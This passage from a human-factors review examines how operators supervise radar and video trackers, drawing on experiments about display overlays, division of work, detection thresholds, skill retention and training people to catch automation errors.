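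The value of an explanation from a tracker would depend largely on what it added to the display. A message that track 7's new signal was close to its predicted position would repeat what the operator can already infer from the marker. A message that the signals assigned to tracks 7 and 12 would fit almost as well if swapped would add information that is not visible on the screen and identify the two tracks to check. Patton's study did not test this design advice, because its participants were looking for a hostile ship and had no tracks to correct.

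### Boxes and paths over video

Video displays draw tracker output over the raw scene. *Evaluation of Attention-Guiding Video Visualization* (Kurzhals, Höferlin and Weiskopf, 2013) used eye tracking to test how this affects attention. Twenty-five people watched surveillance videos and pressed a buzzer whenever a cartoon figure replaced a person or appeared on a car for four seconds. One version put red boxes around all the people and vehicles and darkened the rest of the picture.

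The researchers measured how evenly people looked at the objects with

E = Σ pᵢ e^|ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)|

where pᵢ is the share of gaze that an object received and qᵢ is the share it would have received if people had divided their gaze evenly. A perfectly even division gives 1, and a value of 2 means that objects typically received twice or half their even share. The boxes lowered the value from 1.70 to 1.52, a significant change.

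People did not find more of the cartoon figures with the boxes, however. They averaged 0.94 with the boxes and 0.95 without on a score that combines missed figures with false presses. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, because people found nearly everything in the plain video. They still strongly preferred the boxes for watching over long periods, so an operator's preference for an overlay is poor evidence that it improves detection.

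The boxes in this experiment were accurate and made by hand, so the results do not show how people respond to tracker errors. If two boxes had swapped people, the display would have hidden the error, because every box was red and unnumbered. To reduce clutter, Kurzhals and colleagues also removed the lines where boxes overlapped, which would have made it harder to tell which box belonged to whom when people crossed. Numbered boxes or coloured paths would leave some evidence of a swap, but they would also cover more of the picture.

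Another version in the same experiment showed each object in its own cell of a grid, with the full scene below. If a tracker swapped two people, the red coat in one cell would change to a grey one. Keeping an early picture beside the current one would leave that difference visible for as long as the error lasted, much as the green box does for the checking model in *When Trackers Fail*. People detected errors about as well with the grid as with plain video, but they found it much harder to see where objects were in the scene, rating the grid 3.7 out of 10 for this and plain video 8.6. The grid might therefore suit a brief check after a crossing better than continuous watching.

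### Targets without a box

Marks around objects can help people search by reducing the number of places they skip. *Errors in visual search*, an eye-tracking study in which people looked for a letter T among Ls, found that cues around the items reduced errors mainly by directing attention better. Those cues surrounded every place where the T could be. A tracker that misses someone marks only some of the places worth checking, so its boxes may draw attention away from that person. Darkening everything outside the boxes would also make the person harder to see.

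Imperfect detections can still be useful. *Hotspot*, a surveillance display designed to work with unreliable computer-vision results, supported people better than ordinary video with little or no help from computer vision. Despite this overall benefit, people could do worse on targets that the software missed, so a researcher would need to measure performance on those targets separately.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) showed participants sequences of ten images in which transparent red ellipses marked each person that an AI had detected. In some sequences, the AI had missed people in plain sight, so they had no ellipse. But the participants' task was to judge how safe the AI was, and an introductory video had told them that it might not have attended to every relevant area. A busy operator may not have the same reason to look for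 unmarked people.

The 1995 marine standard protects the view of unmarked targets more directly. It says that the plotting aid's information should not obscure radar targets, the observer should be able to remove unwanted data within three seconds, and separate brightness controls should let the observer turn the tracker's data off completely. A video display could offer the same control, letting the operator search the plain picture for a few seconds before bringing back the boxes.

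## Dividing the work between operator and tracker, and training for it

In the 1998 Canadian experiments, people could choose to track a ship themselves if they expected the tracker to lose it, but they had to take back and reassign every target it dropped. Software that tracks everything saves those steps, but people can no longer choose which ships to track themselves.

### Three ways to divide the work

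In *Comparison of Performance on a Simulated Target Tracking Task* (1997), McFadden and McManus compared three ways of dividing the work. Under assignment, the operator found the targets and decided which ones the tracker would follow. Under full tracking, the operator still found the targets, but the tracker tried to update all of them. Under automatic detection, the tracker also added new targets to the display. They note that an operator who cannot withhold targets from the tracker is more a monitor of the system than an active participant, but needs fewer actions to deal with its errors.

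The table estimates how many fewer clicks the newer system requires. It starts from the click counts in the 1998 simulation and assumes that the newer system removed only the two clicks for taking a target back and the two for assigning it.

| Error | Assignment | Full tracking | Automatic detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost target | Take back, match to a signal, assign again: 7 clicks | Match to a signal: 3 clicks | 3 clicks, unless the software has already given the target a new marker |
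| Two swapped targets | About 18 clicks | About 10 clicks | About 10 clicks |
| Missed target | Add and assign: 4 clicks | Add: 2 clicks | None if the signal is strong enough, otherwise 2 clicks |
| False track | Take back if assigned, then remove | Remove | Remove |

These savings matter most with a mediocre tracker. If a tracker follows 60% of eight targets, an operator who assigns all eight needs about 22 clicks per update to repair the failures, hardly fewer than the 24 needed to update every target by hand. Under full tracking, the same repairs take about 10 clicks. With an 89% tracker, the repairs take about 6 clicks, or about 3 under full tracking.

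Full tracking also removes the main reason to keep a target under manual control, because repairing a failure takes no more clicks than an ordinary manual update. But it prevents the operator from taking over two ships that are about to cross, when the tracker is most likely to make an error that the display does not flag. A designer could avoid this problem by having the software track everything by default and letting the operator take over individual markers.

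### What changed when the software found targets

McFadden and McManus found no difference in hit rate or response time among the three arrangements. Compared with assignment, automatic detection significantly reduced misses and significantly increased false alarms.

Misses could fall without hits rising in this task, because people could also fail on a target by losing it or by matching it to the wrong signal. The software may have added targets that it then failed to hold, for example because their signals faded again. Response times did not differ, which is a little surprising because errors took fewer clicks to correct. People may have spent the saved time searching, or the tracker may have failed too rarely for the saved clicks to matter.

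The rise in false alarms also needs an explanation, because McFadden and McManus had set the detection threshold so that the software would not add noise. The software may have created false alarms while correcting some of its own errors. If a marker jumps to noise, it leaves the target's real signal unmatched, so the software gives that signal a new marker. The ship is then back on the display, but the old marker has become a false alarm.

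If this is what happened, automatic detection limits the harm from some unflagged errors, but the ship's history is lost. A contact that the crew had identified as a warship would return as unknown. Automatic detection does not help with a swap, because a swap leaves no signal unmatched.

### Choosing the detection threshold

Trunk expected almost all radars except the simplest to have automatic detection and tracking as digital processing became faster and cheaper. With automatic detection, someone has to decide how strong a signal must be before the software marks it.

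In the later Canadian experiments, people did slightly better with a low threshold and a moderately reliable tracker, but spent more time on the task. Moderately reliable trackers followed 70–80% of their targets, while reliable ones followed 90–100%.

McFadden credits part of the advantage to the low threshold, which made the software more likely to pick up faint targets but also added some noise. In an invented example, six noise signals arrive in each update, with strengths spread evenly from 1 to 20, and the software marks everything above 15. It would add 1.5 false markers per update on average, or 45 in a 20-minute run. But noise in this simulation vanished after an update or two, so most of these markers would soon get an X. The operator could clear them without judging a faint signal, while a real ship with a strength of 17 would keep its marker.

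With a low threshold, the software therefore runs the test of faint signals that hardly anyone in the 1998 experiments tried. The method would work less well at sea, where echoes from land and waves can persist for many updates and produce false tracks that look real.

When people could adjust the threshold and the tracker themselves, most chose the opposite settings, with a threshold that minimized false alarms and a tracker that updated its tracks consistently. They performed similarly to people in the previous study who had worked with a high threshold and a reliable tracker.

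This was a reasonable choice, since the other settings offered a slight gain for noticeably more work. But operators are in a poor position to judge that tradeoff, because they see every false alarm that a low threshold produces but not the faint ships that a high threshold misses. Similarly, they see each target that an inconsistent tracker drops, but may never learn that a steady one has been following the wrong ship for ten minutes. Unflagged errors therefore tend to last longest under the settings that people find most comfortable.

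McFadden concludes that designers who want to keep operators involved have to make the extra involvement seem worthwhile to operators in the short term. People made the fullest use of automation that seemed to reduce their work. If the extra involvement doesn't seem worthwhile, they will regard it as a burden and use whatever controls they have to get rid of it. Experience may strengthen this preference, since people who had worked with a reliable tracker for a long time made less use of a moderately reliable one.

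### What operators lose when they stop handling the data

Gary Klein, the psychologist whose firm reviewed the planned Canadian systems, studies how experienced people make decisions in the field. His firm warned that operators would see only what the system found and would lose the patterns they need to judge raw data. This warning follows from Klein's account of expertise, in which experts notice when something is out of place because they recognise typical situations. They build this ability by handling data, including data that turn out to mean nothing.

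Some of the evidence comes from interviews. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, describes weapons directors aboard AWACS radar aircraft, whose computers entered and tagged each contact automatically. Some had earlier worked as ground controllers, marking targets on the radar screen with a grease pencil, and felt that marking them by hand had given them a better grasp of the situation. Klein also cites a study of weather forecasters in which the most skilled sometimes plotted data by hand because the computer's plots were too coarse to show subtle local features.

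The controllers' testimony is weak evidence, because people can feel in touch with a situation when they are not, as the naval officers in the Gulf of Tonkin did. The forecasters make a better case, because the computer's plots left out something they needed. A tracker display also leaves out information, since it omits every signal the software rejects.

Klein recommends keeping experienced people actively looking for information and letting them call up the relevant raw data when they need it, rather than showing them everything. Excessive data is also on Klein's list of barriers to expertise, and Klein cites research in which forecasters given more information did not make more accurate forecasts.

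According to McFadden, Klein's firm also pointed out that a report sent from one computer to another reaches only its intended recipient, whereas everyone in the operations room can hear a spoken one. With fewer spoken reports, a colleague is less likely to remark that the slow contact on track 7 was a fast ferry a few minutes ago.

McFadden found that a tracker gave people more time to search for faint targets, but this does not resolve Klein's worry, because the software in those experiments could not find targets itself. The software in the study with adjustable settings was closer to the kind Klein worries about. People let it mark the strong signals but still searched for the faint ones, so they kept practising on the hardest cases.

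An experiment on a different task suggests which skills people lose. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. The students diagnosed faults, ordered repairs and kept the oxygen level in range until each repair was complete. One group did everything by hand. The other three had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and one of these groups had an aid that also carried out the corrective actions. After two hours with the aids, all the students went back to working by hand.

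The students who had used an aid diagnosed faults faster at the end than at the start, even though software had been making the diagnoses. A likely reason is that they had all kept practising diagnosis, since on average they looked at 93.5% of the readings they needed to check the aid's answers. But those whose aid had also carried out the actions became slightly worse at controlling the oxygen by hand, while the other aided students improved.

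This supports Klein's account of how skill develops and fits McFadden's results, because in both experiments people stayed good at the part of the job they still did. Two hours is far too short to test what happens over years in an operations room, but this finding suggests that a tracker operator who regularly compares tracks with signals could stay skilled at judging them, even if software does the updating.

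### Correcting a video tracker

On drone video, the operator often has to notice that a tracker has failed and then restart it. *Human-automation collaborative tracker of fused object*, a US Air Force patent based on provisional applications from 2018 and 2019, reports that existing trackers do not alert the user when tracking degrades or fails. The box around a vehicle drifts off or disappears, with no explanation on the display.

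Crews therefore rely on one another. The patent describes analysts who watch the video in turns of 30 or 60 minutes, and several people watching the same feed when the target is important. Some analysts trace the vehicle on the screen with a finger or a pencil. If they lose it, they can go back through the recording. One operations centre had a sign showing the number of days since a crew had last lost a vehicle.

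One patent proposes a tracker that combines a vehicle's appearance, its motion against the background and a prediction of its path. The tracker calculates a confidence value for each kind of evidence and gives more weight to those with higher values. When confidence is low, it alerts the user by sight and sound and suggests a cause, such as a row of trees partly hiding the vehicle. Before handing over a target, the user can also preview how well the tracker would follow it. The inventors built much of this into a prototype, but the patent gives no evidence that it helps operators recover more lost vehicles or notice more often that the tracker is following the wrong one.

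One of its proposals could make unflagged errors worse. The camera would automatically point at whatever the tracker was following, which would free the camera operator for other work. But if the tracker switched to a similar car, the camera would follow that car and could leave the right one out of the picture. The operator would then be unable to find the right car in the raw video.

Published tests of related systems cover the work around a correction better than the correction itself. *Assessing the Performance of an Automated Video Ground Truthing Application*, by Ralph, Irvine and colleagues, describes software for marking the positions of objects in recorded video. A person draws a box around an object in one frame, and the software looks for the best match in the frames that follow. The person then approves or corrects each box, and the software flags any frame where it cannot find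 the object.

The researchers tested it on 250 frames of drone video showing one truck driving past a parked tank. Eight people marked the truck by hand in every fifth frame, taking about 35 seconds per frame. The software took 0.6 seconds per frame and needed only one hand-drawn box to start from. Its boxes overlapped with people's boxes by about 94% on average. They were about 0.7 pixels off vertically, mostly because the starting box was half a pixel too low. This error was tiny, but it shows that a tracker can carry a person's mistake through a whole clip.

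The truck never crossed another moving vehicle, so people did not have to correct a failure. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to approve the boxes. If each check took two seconds, each frame would take 2.6 seconds in total, and the software would be about 13 times as fast instead of 58. That is still a large saving, but human checking would take up more than three quarters of the remaining time. Making the tracker faster would then save little, and people would be tempted to check less.

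Making targets quicker to select can also help. Hild, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Pilot study on real-time motion detection in UAS video data*, had ten people look for moving targets in drone video, with and without software that detected motion. When people used this software and selected targets by looking at them, they made up to 62% more correct selections and reported less workload. Hild and colleagues point out that interacting with such software also adds work. Selecting by gaze could reduce that work when someone has to put a tracker back on a target, but only after they have noticed that it is on the wrong one.

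### Training with automation failures

Warning people that automation can fail is often ineffective. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Letting people experience failures has worked better in experiments, although these used the spacecraft simulation, not a tracker.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a study of 23 engineering students who used an aid that sounded an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. All of them were told that the aid might fail. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

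In their second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues used wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them saw one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. The table compares people who had experienced a failure with those who had only heard a warning.

| Failure experienced | Later failure | Checking, warning only | Checking, with experience | Overlooked the failure, warning only | Overlooked the failure, with experience |
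|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | First missed alarm | 14.4 requests for data per minute | 19.1 requests for data per minute | 80% | 18% |
| Missed alarms | Wrong diagnosis | About 60% of relevant readings | About 60% of relevant readings | About 74% | About 74% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | 92.0% of necessary readings | 97.4% of necessary readings | 20% | 5% |

Experiencing a failure made people check more and detect more, but only for that kind of failure. Students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent looked at the system more often in quiet periods but were no more careful with its diagnoses. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found that trainees who had received wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more while the aid was silent.

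The study of missed alarms had only about ten people in each group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is also unclear how much of the better detection was due to the additional checking, because the students who noticed the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it.

People can look at the right data and still miss an automated aid's error. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 6 had not looked at everything they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. In the first experiment, people who caught a wrong diagnosis had spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who accepted it had not slowed down. This suggests that people training to supervise a tracker should practise deciding whether two markers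 have swapped, as well as learning to look at crossings more often.

One early failure kept people checking nearly everything for the whole two-hour session, even after their trust in the aid recovered. Trust had dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return. The experiment does not show whether the habit would last for weeks.

Operators can also learn this lesson from a failure on the job. Only 22% of the students who had trained without failures overlooked the second missed alarm, close to the 18% of those who had trained with failures. But errors in the spacecraft simulation eventually become visible; for instance, the warning light stays red after a wrong repair. An operator who overlooks a tracker's swap may never find out and so learn nothing from it.

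An instructor would therefore have to show trainees the tracker's errors, for example by pausing just after a crossing, while the trail still shows the kink, and then replaying the true paths. Drills with lost targets alone would probably not help people notice swaps, because the effects of training were so specific. Trainees would need to see swaps, markers that have jumped to noise, and ships the software never found.

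Operators would also need to know how common these errors are in practice. Someone who sees two failures in every ten events during training may expect the same rate on watch and spend so much time checking tracks that they miss new ships.
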